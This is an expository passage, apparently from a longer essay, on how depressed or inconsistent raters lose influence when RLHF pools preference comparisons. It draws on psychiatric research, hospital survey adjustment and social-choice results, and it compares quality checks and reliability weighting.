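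Later evidence is divided. In *Does Mother–Child Interaction Mediate the Relation*, mothers with more depressive symptoms reported more problems in their children, but the children did not report more depressive symptoms. The researchers took this as support for the idea that depression distorts mothers' reports. In a Dutch study described in *Maternal Mental Health and Children's Problem Behaviours*, a parent's mental health was linked to a child's problems when the same parent reported both, but the link was weak or absent when the other parent described the child. By contrast, *Longitudinal Linkages Between Parent-Child Discrepancies in Reports on Parental Autonomy Support* found no relation between parents' depressive symptoms and how far parents and children disagreed about the parents' behaviour. Researchers still treat the possible bias as a reason for caution, as in the 2026 paper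 *A prospective investigation of whether parent psychopathology explains the relationship*.

Disagreement between two people does not show which of them is wrong. A teacher sees a child only at school, and a child may not mention some problems. *The effects of maternal depression on their perception*, a study by researchers in Finland, compared symptom reports from 222 internationally adopted children and their adoptive mothers, who do not share the genes that could complicate the comparison. The mothers' own depressive symptoms affected the size of the disagreement. But mothers on average reported fewer symptoms than the children did (0.25 against 0.38), so a mother who reports more than the average mother is not necessarily less accurate.

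The dispute gives developers a reason to check a depressed rater's unusual judgments independently before treating them as errors. No such check is possible when she is choosing between two accurate replies, because her preference is what the developer wants to measure.

### How hospital surveys adjust for mental health

US health officials face a similar problem and routinely correct for it. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) oversees HCAHPS, a national survey of patients' experiences in hospital, and publishes each hospital's results. Starting with patients discharged in the third quarter of 2018, CMS has adjusted the results for how patients rate their own mental health.

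CMS's *Updated Patient-Mix Adjustment* (2019) adjusts for self-rated mental health because it strongly predicts patients' answers and varies between hospitals. This variation became more important when hospitals for military veterans joined the published results. About 22% of their respondents described their mental health as fair or poor, roughly twice the share elsewhere.

The current figures are in HCAHPS's *Patient-mix Coefficients for October 2026* (2026). Patients rate their mental health on five levels, from 1 for excellent to 5 for poor. With the survey's other adjustment factors held equal, each step towards poor makes a patient 4.56 percentage points less likely to give the hospital the most favourable overall rating. A patient in poor mental health is therefore about 18 points less likely to do so than one in excellent mental health. The correction for this factor is:

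adjusted score = original score + 4.56 × (hospital's average level − national average level)

The national average level is 2.342, so a hospital whose patients averaged 2.842, half a step worse, would gain about 2.3 points. Few hospitals differ from the average by that much. When CMS introduced the adjustment, it estimated that most scores would change by one point or less.

Each step towards poor mental health raises the chance of the least favourable rating by only 1.33 points, so most of the people who leave the top category move to the middle one. A general shift downwards or a compressed range of ratings could produce this pattern.

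The adjustment is fair only if patients in worse mental health receive the same care as other patients but rate it lower. AHRQ, the federal agency for research on healthcare quality, explains in slides that an adjustment factor must vary among patients of the same provider, so that analysts can separate its effect from the quality of care. But staff in the same hospital may listen less carefully to patients in poor mental health. If they do, some of the low ratings are accurate, and the adjustment partly hides the worse care.

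The same correction could matter for feedback on one reply at a time, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in many chatbots. A user who rates everything lower would press thumbs-down more often, whatever the quality of the reply. The correction would have no effect on comparisons between replies.

### What depressed people want from a chatbot

For *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Self-Management*, Yoo, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people in the United States whom clinicians had diagnosed with major depression. During the interviews, they tried Zenny, a chatbot the researchers had built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants asked it for help with tasks such as setting small goals, explaining their depression to someone they trusted, getting out of the house or finding a new therapist.

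Unlike the depressed rater in the opening example, participants did not reject encouragement. One was reassured when Zenny told her not to be hard on herself if she failed to finish an activity, and another liked being able to talk without fear of judgment. They complained more often about advice that did not fit their circumstances. Zenny recommended staying active to a woman who found that difficult because of fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain. Several participants wanted Zenny to ask about their situation before listing suggestions. They also worried about what would happen to the private information they would share in answering.

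These people might well have preferred a third reply to both in the example, perhaps one that acknowledged the hard weeks and then asked what the writer could manage. A comparison would miss that preference because it records only which of the available replies a rater prefers. But Yoo and colleagues had no comparison group of people without depression, who may also dislike advice that ignores their circumstances. Their interviews with 17 participants reveal some of the wishes people have, but the sample is too small to show how common those wishes are.

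Many participants also said that a chatbot could not replace human support. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found the same wish for human support in a larger group not selected for depression. In their study, 150 users and 23 licensed therapists read answers to real patients' questions, some written by therapists and some by AI models. Both groups rated the AI answers as clearer, more respectful and more supportive, but expressed a stronger preference for support from a human therapist. Someone can rate a reply highly and still want another kind of help, which they cannot express by choosing between two AI replies.

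*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) provides much more data on what people use chatbots for. It covers 187,093 ChatGPT conversations from 766 people in the US, the UK and Canada, who also completed an eight-question survey of recent depressive symptoms. On that survey, 195 of the participants scored at or above the usual threshold for moderate symptoms.

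On average, 5.7% of the conversations in this higher-symptom group were about mental health, compared with 3.1% in the rest, and 2.2% were about loneliness, compared with 0.8%. The higher-symptom group also had a larger share of its ChatGPT conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. (14.2% against 9.7%). In a subset that combined all the health and mental health conversations with an equal number of others, the higher-symptom group sought support in 11.3% of conversations, compared with 5.3% for the rest. Another AI model labelled the topics, and Sehgal and colleagues did not check its labels against human judgments.

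These figures describe usage, not preference. Sehgal and colleagues did not ask participants which replies they liked, and a depressed person who writes about loneliness at two in the morning may want the same reply as anyone else in that situation.

What people ask about could still affect how they rate single replies. If depressed users rate everything a little lower and also ask more often about loneliness, replies about loneliness will get lower ratings even when they are as good as replies on other topics. A developer comparing average ratings across topics could then try to fix replies that had nothing wrong with them. Correcting for this by guessing who is depressed would be hard. Sehgal and colleagues' best model for identifying the higher-symptom group from their language ranked a random member of that group above a random other participant only 59% of the time, compared with 50%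 by chance.

People may also want different things only on certain prompts. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that strained raters' preference for immediate validation will be strongest on prompts about distress, crisis, loneliness or loss, and close to absent on neutral requests for information. They reason partly that people use their current feelings as a clue to how good something is. The prediction is untested, but a similar pattern in depression would fit both the choices of sad music and the interviews.

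If depressed raters lose influence, the pooled result changes only where they want something different from other raters. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a quarter of raters are depressed, about the proportion with higher symptoms in Sehgal and colleagues' study, and that inconsistent choices reduce their share of the total weight from a quarter to a fifth. Suppose also that 51% of them favour the plain reply, compared with 32% of everyone else, the same percentages as for the sad music. Pooled support for the plain reply would fall from about 37% to 36%. If both groups favoured it equally often, support would not change. Depressed people may have the same preferences as other raters for most of what they ask a chatbot, since about 94% of the higher-symptom group's conversations were about something other than mental health.

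## How pooling judgments turns consistency into influence

If preferences are mild, depressed raters' choices would have to be about 75% as consistent as everyone else's for their influence to fall from a quarter to a fifth, as supposed above. They lose influence because the standard method fits one set of scores to everyone's choices. *PEBS* (2026), a proposal for adjusting to differences between raters, points out that this method drops the record of who made each judgment. A developer then knows how often one reply beat another, but not whether a near-even result came from mild preferences, erratic choices or two groups that disagree.

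### From many raters to one fitted gap

Let each rater have their own β and their own gap, with a positive gap for someone who prefers reply A and a negative gap for someone who prefers reply B. Rater i picks A with probability σ(βᵢ × gapᵢ). If all raters judge the pair equally often, A's pooled win rate is the average of these probabilities. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, start from the same average. A reward model that is free to give this pair any scores will match the pooled win rate exactly:

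fitted gap = σ⁻¹(average of σ(βᵢ × gapᵢ))

Here σ⁻¹(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which turns a probability back into a gap.

The logistic curve is nearly straight around zero, where σ(x) ≈ 1/2 + x/4. Even at x = 1 the straight line gives 0.75, close to the true value of 0.73. If all the gaps are small, A's pooled win rate is therefore about 1/2 plus a quarter of the average of βᵢ × gapᵢ. The fitted gap is small too, so the win rate is also about 1/2 plus a quarter of the fitted gap. Setting the two equal gives the central result:

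fitted gap ≈ average of (βᵢ × gapᵢ)

Each rater's preference counts in proportion to their consistency, β. A rater with half the usual β moves the fitted gap half as far as a rater with the usual β who values the two replies the same way. A rater with β = 0 picks at random, so they add nothing to the sum, but they still count in the average and pull the fitted gap towards zero.

Under the same approximation, if a fraction h of raters have consistency β and the rest have a consistency of 1, the first group's share of the total influence is hβ / (hβ + 1 − h). With h = 0.25 and β = 0.75, the group makes up 25% of the raters and has 20% of the influence.

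In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) assume that people's values depend on a fixed list of features of the replies, and that the model faces the same mix of choices in use as in training. Under these assumptions, they prove that people fare, on average, as if the model drew one rater at random for each choice and followed that rater's pick. Inconsistent raters are drawn as often as anyone else, but their picks are closer to random.

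They also prove that raters always gain influence by choosing more decisively than their real preferences warrant. A rater who treats every slight preference as firm therefore has more say than an equally opinionated rater whose choices reflect hesitation.

Even when a method estimates a separate β for each rater, as in *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026), picks still depend only on the product of β and the gap. An erratic rater therefore loses as much influence as one who feels little difference between the replies, although the outcome may matter more to one than to the other.

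### When lower consistency changes the result

Suppose 70% of raters prefer the upbeat reply by 0.2 and the other 30% prefer the plain reply by 0.6. The upbeat reply's average value relative to the plain one is 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.6 = −0.04, so the plain reply is better on average because the smaller group feels more strongly. If everyone has β = 1, the upbeat reply wins 49.1% of comparisons, and the reward model correctly scores the plain reply higher.

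If the minority's β is 0.5 instead, its members pick the upbeat reply about 43% of the time, up from 35%. The upbeat reply then wins 51.3% of comparisons and gets the higher score, although nobody's values have changed. The last column of the table shows how often the trained model would give the upbeat reply if training reached its ideal end point, assuming a penalty strength of 0.2 and a starting model that gives the two replies equally often.

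| Minority's β | Upbeat reply's pooled win rate | Fitted gap in its favour | How often the trained model gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.1% | −0.035 | 46% |
| 0.89 | 49.6% | −0.017 | 48% |
| 0.5 | 51.3% | +0.050 | 56% |

The result flips when the minority's β falls below about 0.79. Research on depression gives little reason to expect a drop that large. Pike and Robinson's conventional meta-analysis put patients' consistency 0.215 standard deviations below that of controls. Converting this to β requires assuming how much people vary. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the patients' β is about 0.89 of the controls', and the plain reply stays ahead. A group with 30% of the raters would then have about 28% of the influence. The result would flip only if the standard deviation were nearly as large as the mean.

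The gap Smith and colleagues first found between people with substance use disorders and controls was slightly larger, at 14%. A gap that size would bring the upbeat reply's win rate to 49.7%, so it would still lose.

Even these modest effects occur only if the whole minority is less consistent than the majority. If equal proportions of both groups were depressed, lower consistency would reduce both groups' contributions to the sum by the same factor. The fitted gap would shrink, but the plain reply would still score higher.

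The example was also chosen to be close, and in a real dataset chance could easily produce a flip of this size. A developer would need about 13,000 comparisons of this one pair to distinguish a win rate of 49.1% from an even split by two standard errors. Reward models need far fewer comparisons of any one pair because they learn from many similar pairs, so lower consistency would matter most where it weakens the same preference across thousands of similar pairs.

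According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects keep only the majority verdict on each pair. This makes close results more sensitive to the minority's β before any model is fitted. With five independent raters per pair, the upbeat reply would win 48.3% of the majority verdicts when the minority's β is 1 and 52.4% when it is 0.5, a shift nearly twice as large as in the individual picks. When one reply is far ahead, however, the majority verdict would stay the same, which can completely hide a loss of influence.

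### When preferences are strong

A rater's influence is proportional to β only on the steep, nearly straight part of the logistic curve. Further out, the curve flattens because no rater can pick a reply more than 100% of the time. A rater moves the pooled win rate by the distance between their chance of picking A and 50%, which is at most 50 points. The next table shows how halving a rater's β changes that distance.

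| β × gap | Chance of picking the preferred reply | Chance after halving β | Influence lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 52% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 62% | 47% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 39% |
| 4 | 98% | 88% | 21% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 95% | 9% |

A depressed rater who finds one of two replies insulting would therefore lose little influence even if depression halved her consistency, because she would still reject that reply about 19 times out of 20. When choices are nearly certain, each rater counts as one vote, as Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove.

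Giving each rater one vote removes the advantage that a smaller group had from caring more. If the preferences in the example are multiplied by ten, 70% of raters prefer the upbeat reply by 2 and 30% prefer the plain reply by 6. The plain reply still has the higher average value, but with β = 1 for everyone, the upbeat reply now wins 62% of comparisons. The minority loses even though its members are just as consistent as the majority. Halving the minority's β would raise the upbeat reply's win rate by only one percentage point.

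Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe how this could hurt people. In their example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most customers gain slightly, while some low-income students miss information they need to pay for college. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Limiting each person's influence stops a few people with very strong views from deciding how a chatbot treats everyone else.

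In a similar example from *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025), 70% of people prefer one option by 1, and the other 30% prefer the alternative by an amount that can grow without limit. However large that amount becomes, the majority's option still wins about 51% of comparisons. *The Sign Estimator* also shows that, under one assumption about how replies vary, pooling weights each person's values by the average of p(1 − p), where p is that person's chance of picking a given reply. The value of p(1 − p) is 0.25 when both replies are equally likely to be picked and close to zero when the choice is nearly certain.

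As people care more, the weight on each unit of their preference shrinks, but they have more units, so their total influence levels off at a full vote. Aouad and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that the people who care most are ignored in the limit. If pooling ignored this 30%, the majority's option would win 73% of comparisons instead of 51%.

### Pooling as a Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when there are more than two replies, a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks them in the same order as a voting rule called the Borda count. A reply's Borda score here is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

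At the best fit, no small change to a reply's score can make the recorded picks more probable. This requires each reply's predicted average win rate to equal its actual rate in the raters' picks, which is its Borda score. A reply with a higher fitted score always has a higher predicted average win rate, so ranking replies by fitted score gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score.

Each rater's consistency affects these win rates. A consistent rater adds nearly a full win to a favourite reply and nearly nothing to a disliked one, while an inconsistent rater adds about half a win to each. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, given enough data, pooling ranks replies by their average value if everybody's picks contain the same kind of random noise, whichever reply they are judging. The guarantee no longer holds if one camp is noisier than another.

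A reply can also win a Borda count without being many people's favourite. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third slightly prefer a medium length. Pooling puts the medium summary first, although its average value is the lowest of the three. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this is one reason some models feel like "the safe average". This can help raters with flat responses. The third group's mild preference wins because the other two groups oppose each other and each person gets only one vote, however strong their preference.

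The Borda result assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every reply. A real reward model has to score replies that no rater has seen, using the same internal settings for all of them. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can rank one reply below another even when every rater prefers the first.

Sometimes no set of scores can match the pooled picks. Dong and colleagues give an example in which the first reply beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in two thirds of comparisons. To match each result, the winner's score would have to be ln 2, or about 0.69, higher than the loser's, but the gaps between scores must add up to zero around the circle. The model's predictions must therefore be wrong for at least one of the three pairs, and the share formula above then gives only a rough estimate of each rater's influence.

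### How much value pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how badly pooling can serve people on average. In their model, each user values every reply between 0 and 1, and all users share the same β. A training method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average value any policy could achieve to the average value the method delivers. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means users may get only half the value they could have had.

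Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible replies. This equals 1.08 at β = 1, 2.5 at β = 5 and 5.0 at β = 10. Standard RLHF, without the penalty for drifting from the starting model, has a distortion of at most the square of this figure, or 25 at β = 10. For large β its distortion is at least roughly β itself.

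The formula compares two slopes of the logistic curve. The chance of picking a reply rises at a rate of 25 percentage points per unit of β × gap near zero, but by an average of only 5 points per unit between 0 and 10. At β = 10, the strongest possible preference therefore counts for a fifth as much per unit of value as a very mild one.

Suppose that 4.8% of users value one special reply at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special reply at 0 and the others at 0.01. With β = 10, the special reply wins half of its comparisons against each of the others, so every pair of replies is tied in the pooled data. Yet the special reply's average value is 0.048, five times that of any other reply. A developer with unlimited comparisons from this population could not tell which reply was the special one.

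More consistent users make the worst case worse because some inconsistency shows how strongly people feel. If all users have the same β, someone who picks a reply 55% of the time prefers it less than someone who picks it 73% of the time, and the pooled win rate reflects the difference. When everyone picks their favourite almost every time, mild and strong preferences look alike. These bounds assume unlimited data, so they leave out a drawback of inconsistency. Less consistent choices bring win rates closer to 50%, and a developer then needs more comparisons to see which reply is ahead.

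With the drift penalty, RLHF can do much worse. Gölz and colleagues construct cases in which its distortion grows exponentially with β. The reward model fits the pairs that raters compare often and may rank a rarely compared pair in the wrong order, and the penalty can force training to choose between the two replies in that pair. Nash learning from human feedback works from win rates without turning them into scores, and it achieves the best possible guarantee. But that guarantee covers the average over all users, and *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that it does not extend to subgroups, so a method could meet it while serving depressed users badly.

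Real preferences may be far from these worst cases. Wojtowicz and colleagues studied people's choices in four areas: kidney allocation, food donations, self-driving car dilemmas and chatbot replies. Pooling approaches one vote per person when choices are nearly certain, and in these areas that rule lost only a limited fraction of the best achievable value, because small groups with very strong preferences did not face large, mildly opposed majorities as they do in the worst cases. Despite this acceptable average, pooling left some of the 2,387 raters of chatbot replies worse off than a random choice between the replies would have, in a simulation where everyone's choices were nearly certain.

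### One group's consistency and everyone's

The derivation suggests that people have less influence when their consistency, β, is lower than another group's. This is compatible with the distortion bounds, which suggest that people get less value when β is higher for everyone.

In an example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally large groups judge three replies. The first group values them at 6, 1 and 4, and the second at 3, 9 and 4, so the second reply has the highest average value, 5 against 4.5 for the first. But with β = 1 for everyone, the first reply has the highest Borda score, 53.6% against 51.1% for the second, because the second group's very strong preference for the second reply counts for little more than an ordinary one. If everyone's β is halved, the second reply leads by 53.4% to 52.0%. If only the second group's β is halved, the first reply's lead widens to 57.5% against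 48.3%.

The 70/30 example behaves in the same way. The plain reply wins when everyone's β is 1, but it would lose if everyone's β rose above about 3.5. It would also lose if the minority's β fell below 0.79 while everyone else's stayed at 1. The influence of depressed raters therefore depends on their consistency relative to other raters and on how far apart the replies are in value.

A developer could estimate where a rater's choices lie on the curve by showing them the same pair twice, far enough apart that they have forgotten their first answer. The rater will give the same answer both times about 61% of the time if β × gap is 1, 91% if it is 3, and over 99% if it is 6. The developer could then tell whether a further fall in consistency could reduce the rater's influence much.

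The depressed rater who might well pick the other reply next week is on the steep part of the curve. Pooling would preserve most of her influence on replies she finds unacceptable, and reduce it most where she only slightly prefers one tone or length. These preferences may matter little in any one comparison, but they recur across thousands of prompts and help shape a chatbot's usual style.

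## Quality checks and what a rater is there to do

A developer who shows raters the same pair twice has to decide what to do about those who change their answer. The developer can keep their picks and treat near-even results with more caution, or remove these raters from the data. A quality check that removes them eliminates their influence, which plain pooling only reduces.

### How developers check raters

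Developers can choose among several kinds of check:

- Attention checks are items that anyone who reads them should answer in the same way, such as an instruction to choose the second option.
- Gold-standard answers are judgments that the developer or an expert has already made. Raters who often depart from them fail.
- Agreement scores compare a rater's picks with those of other raters.
- Consistency scores compare a rater's picks with the same person's earlier picks on identical or similar items.

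Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, point out that a preference comparison usually has no true answer to check against, since people may legitimately prefer different replies. They propose checking whether raters agree with themselves instead, and analyse contracts that tie pay to the result. Under such a contract, a depressed rater who read every reply carefully but felt little difference between them could earn less than a colleague with stronger preferences.

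Selecting raters who agree with the developer can also exclude people who share its preferences but choose less consistently. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) reports that when OpenAI recruited raters for InstructGPT, a 2022 model, it tended to reject applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. Suppose an applicant has the same preferences as the researchers and judges pairs of responses whose rewards differ by 2. With β = 1, the applicant picks the researchers' favourite 88% of the time and passes. With β = 0.5, the figure is 73% and the applicant fails. In research from 2022, Anthropic did not filter raters on agreement and banned only a small number whose work was very poor.

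Carelessness and low choice consistency can look the same in some data but not in all. *How Humans Help LLMs* treats a careless rater as someone who judges some pairs properly and chooses at random for the rest. The table compares such a rater with a careful rater whose β is low.

| Rater | Picks the preferred reply when the gap is 1 | When the gap is 6 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1, always careful | 73% | 99.8% |
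| β = 0.5, always careful | 62% | 95% |
| β = 1, careful 53% of the time | 62% | 76% |

An attention check works like a comparison with a very large gap in reward, so the careless rater would fail it far more often than the careful rater with a low β. A consistency score based on close pairs could not distinguish the two.

Such a score also needs a lot of data. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater. For pairs with a gap of 1, halving a rater's β from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance that they repeat an answer only from 61% to 53%. Distinguishing those two rates by two standard errors would take about 160 repeated pairs. A developer who removed raters based on 20 close pairs would be choosing them mostly by chance.

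### The case for removing careless answers

Participants who answer carelessly can appear depressed when they are not. Suppose 10% of people have some symptom, and a questionnaire asks about it on a five-point scale that starts at "never". Someone who clicks at random will report at least some level of the symptom 80% of the time. If a fifth of participants click at random, they make up two thirds of those who report it. They will also seem erratic in any game or rating task they rush, so the data will show a link between the symptom and inconsistent choice even if none exists.

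*Inattentive responding can induce spurious associations between task behaviour and symptom measures* (Zorowitz, Solis and colleagues, 2023) reports this pattern among 386 online workers. Participants filled in symptom questionnaires, then learned by trial and error which of three options gave a reward most often. The questionnaires included a few statements that almost nobody could truthfully endorse; a well-known example of this type is "I competed in the 1917 Summer Olympic Games". About 22% of participants failed at least one of these checks, but only 7% played the game no better than chance. The share scoring above the cut-off for depression fell from 17.4% to 9.3% when the researchers excluded participants who failed a check.

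In the full sample, depression scores correlated with almost every measure of play, including choice consistency. The exclusions removed these correlations, but dropping the same number of people at random left most of the correlations in place. A larger sample would not have helped, because careless answers push the result in one direction instead of averaging out. In a second sample of 393 people, who played a different game, 14% failed a check and the false correlations appeared again.

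A team that compared depressed and healthy raters online without attention checks could easily conclude that depression makes people choose replies erratically. This is a good reason to use the checks in research on raters, and there is some evidence that depressed people do not fail them more often than others. When Zorowitz and colleagues gave similar checks to 35 patients with major depression and 17 healthy controls, the patients failed in 10 of 45 sessions (22%) and the controls in 6 of 20 (30%). These samples are too small to rule out a difference in either direction.

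Harder tests may be more likely to screen out real patients along with people who are not trying. In *New principles and new paths needed for online research in mental health*, Donegan and Gillan (2022) describe making participants read a page of instructions and later pass a test of their understanding. The quality of their data improved dramatically. However, they warn that lapses of attention and low motivation, which could cause a patient to fail such a test, are common in some conditions.

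Researchers still disagree about how much careless answering explains. *Biased and inattentive responding contribute to apparent metacognitive biases in mental health* (Sarna, Dar and Mazor, 2026) examines a reported link between psychiatric symptoms and people's confidence in their own decisions. Careless participants in the experiment rated their confidence at 0.65 on average, compared with 0.54 for attentive ones, and scored much higher for obsessive-compulsive symptoms. The correlation between these symptoms and confidence was 0.28 in the full sample, but fell to 0.11 once the researchers removed careless participants and adjusted for some people's habit of giving high ratings whatever the question.

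In October, Gillan, Fleming and colleagues (2026) replied in *Disentangling biases in responding from substantive effects in computational psychiatry* that the link is not just an artefact. They reanalysed the same data with depression symptoms, obsessive-compulsive symptoms, age and sex in one model. Both kinds of symptom were still related to confidence after the two corrections, in opposite directions. They also cited a sample of patients in which only 8.3% were inattentive and a sample of unpaid volunteers in which fewer than 1% were. In both samples, confidence was linked to compulsivity, a broader trait.

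In *Reply to Gillan et al* (2026), Sarna and colleagues answered that weak checks find few careless people. The volunteers faced a single check item, and in their own study one such item caught only 39% of careless participants. Even if the volunteers' item caught no more than that, fewer than 3% of them would have been careless. Sarna and colleagues' stronger argument is that careless and biased answering have effects roughly ten times as large as the disputed link, so a small amount left in the data might be enough to produce it. They also argued that adjusting for depression can create a false link, and that researchers should assume response bias until they can rule it out.

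The dispute is about confidence, and only part of it applies to choices between replies. A rater who habitually gives high ratings would raise both replies' scores and leave the comparison unchanged. Careless picks do affect comparisons, but if they are random, removing them widens the fitted gap without changing which reply is ahead. But removing raters who read carefully and want something different can change which reply is ahead.

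### What weighting by reliability does

Instead of removing inconsistent raters, a developer can keep them and give their picks less weight. Suppose the reward model assumes that all raters share one gap, g, and the developer knows each rater's β. Let yᵢ be 1 if rater i picks reply A and 0 if they pick B. The value of g that makes the recorded picks most probable satisfies

sum of βᵢ × (yᵢ − σ(βᵢ × g)) = 0

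Plain pooling has no βᵢ in front of the bracket and uses σ(g) inside it. Now suppose the raters in fact have different gaps. If these are small, yᵢ averages about 1/2 + βᵢ × gapᵢ / 4, and σ(βᵢ × g) is about 1/2 + βᵢ × g / 4. Putting both into the equation gives

fitted gap ≈ sum of (βᵢ² × gapᵢ) / sum of βᵢ²

Reliability weighting counts consistency twice, because an inconsistent rater's picks are already closer to an even split before the developer discounts them. Compared with a rater at β = 1, a rater at β = 0.5 has half the influence under plain pooling and a quarter under reliability weighting. If a quarter of raters have β = 0.75 and the rest have β = 1, reliability weighting reduces the first group's share of the influence from 20% to 16%.

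This weighting is the best possible if all raters are estimating the same fact. One pick from a rater with consistency β gives an estimate of the gap with a variance of about 4/β², so four picks at β = 0.5 provide as much information as one pick at β = 1. The most precise average weights each estimate by one over its variance, which here means by β².

However, the gain in precision can be small. If half the raters have β = 1 and half have β = 0.5, a developer who ignores the difference and rescales the pooled gap needs only about 11% more comparisons for the same precision. If half the raters pick at random, the developer needs twice as many. Most of the benefit therefore comes from giving less weight to raters whose picks carry almost no information, and attention checks can already find many of them.

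The same weights do harm when raters want different things. In the earlier example, 30% of raters preferred the plain reply more strongly than the other 70% preferred the upbeat one. Under plain pooling, the upbeat reply won only if the minority's β fell below about 0.79. Reliability weighting raises that threshold to about 0.89, almost exactly the value that the rough conversion of Pike and Robinson's conventional estimate gave for patients. With these weights, the 14% drop that Smith and colleagues first measured in people with substance use disorders would be enough to make the upbeat reply win if it affected the whole minority and nobody else.

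Developers have to estimate β, and assuming that all raters share one reward affects the estimate. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, fit one reward for everyone and a measure of each rater's "rationality", which plays the role of β. They predict rationality from background information such as age or gender. A developer could add a depression score to that information, and a depressed rater's feedback would then be given less weight along with the rest of the group's, even if that rater chose very consistently.

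Their method also allows β to be negative, which they interpret as non-expert or even adversarial behaviour. When a rater's β is negative, the fit counts each of their picks as evidence for the other reply. If most raters preferred upbeat replies to some prompts and one group reliably preferred plain ones, that group could get a negative β on those prompts, even though its members were neither careless nor hostile.

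*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) weights individual comparisons instead of raters. A comparison keeps its full weight of 1 if the model favors the reply the rater picked or only mildly favors the other one. If the model strongly favors the other reply, the weight falls and can reach 0, at which point training treats the pick as a vote for that other reply. In tests, the trained model's win rate did not fall as the share of reversed labels rose from 10% to 30%.

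The reversed labels are errors by design, so these tests do not show what happens to sincere minority preferences. Mild preferences would mostly keep their weight, which helps hesitant raters, but a firm preference that few others share could be counted as its opposite. Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on what one pick can reveal. Even if the developer knew that the true gap was 2 and that half the labels were reversed, the best possible test would misjudge 12% of the labels, because honest raters pick the less-liked reply that often.

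### What happened when researchers filtered inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistency that is hard to explain as a difference in taste. On separate occasions, one rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which a user says "Hello" and the chatbot offers to help. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems, but 0 to the same request in different words. When two prompts made the same request in different words, 16.7% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points. Ghafouri and colleagues say that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks, so carelessness does not account for all of them.

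The evidence on filtering comes from only one of the paper's two datasets, PluriHarms, in which about 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The more consistent half of raters gave scores 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half that difference, or 6.6 points, but the full 13.2 points is described in the abstract as the shift that filtering causes.

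The main text's figure of 18.6% for prompts whose majority verdict flipped also needs care. An appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters per prompt. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. If 17 flips correspond to 18.6%, 11 correspond to about 12%. The flips show that the two halves disagree about harm, but they give no reason to trust one half over the other.

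That choice depends on what the inconsistency score measures. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and compared how much each rater's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied within random sets of prompts that the same person had rated. They did not show anyone the same prompt twice for this analysis. A rater who scores every prompt about self-harm at 95 therefore counts as more consistent than one who distinguishes a worried parent's question from a request for methods. Some of the raters this filter removes may be reading more closely than those it keeps.

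Demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in how inconsistent raters were, so a developer could not use them to screen raters in advance. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting by inconsistency produces a better reward model.

### Extension, evidence and authority

Whether a filter is fair depends partly on why the developer asked for the judgment. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. Under *extension*, they apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. Under *evidence*, they help the designers learn a fact, or learn what people in a community believe or want. Under *authority*, they decide as representatives of the public, and their judgment counts because of who they are, even if the designers disagree.

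Coyne explains for which rater roles gold-standard answers and agreement scores are appropriate. The table also covers attention checks and consistency weights, based on the same reasoning and the derivation above.

| Role of the raters | Attention checks | Gold-standard answers and agreement scores | Less weight for inconsistent raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
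| Give evidence about a fact | Yes | Yes, if someone has verified the answers | Yes |
| Give evidence about what people want | Yes | No | No |
| Decide as representatives | Yes, with a chance to answer again | No | No |

If raters serve as an extension of the designers, a rater who disagrees with the designers has made a mistake, and the designers may overrule or remove them. OpenAI's 75% rule fits this role, and its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. If raters instead give evidence about what people want, their disagreement is part of what the developer is trying to measure. Removing unusual or hesitant raters would bias the result, much as discarding voters who were slow to decide would bias a poll.

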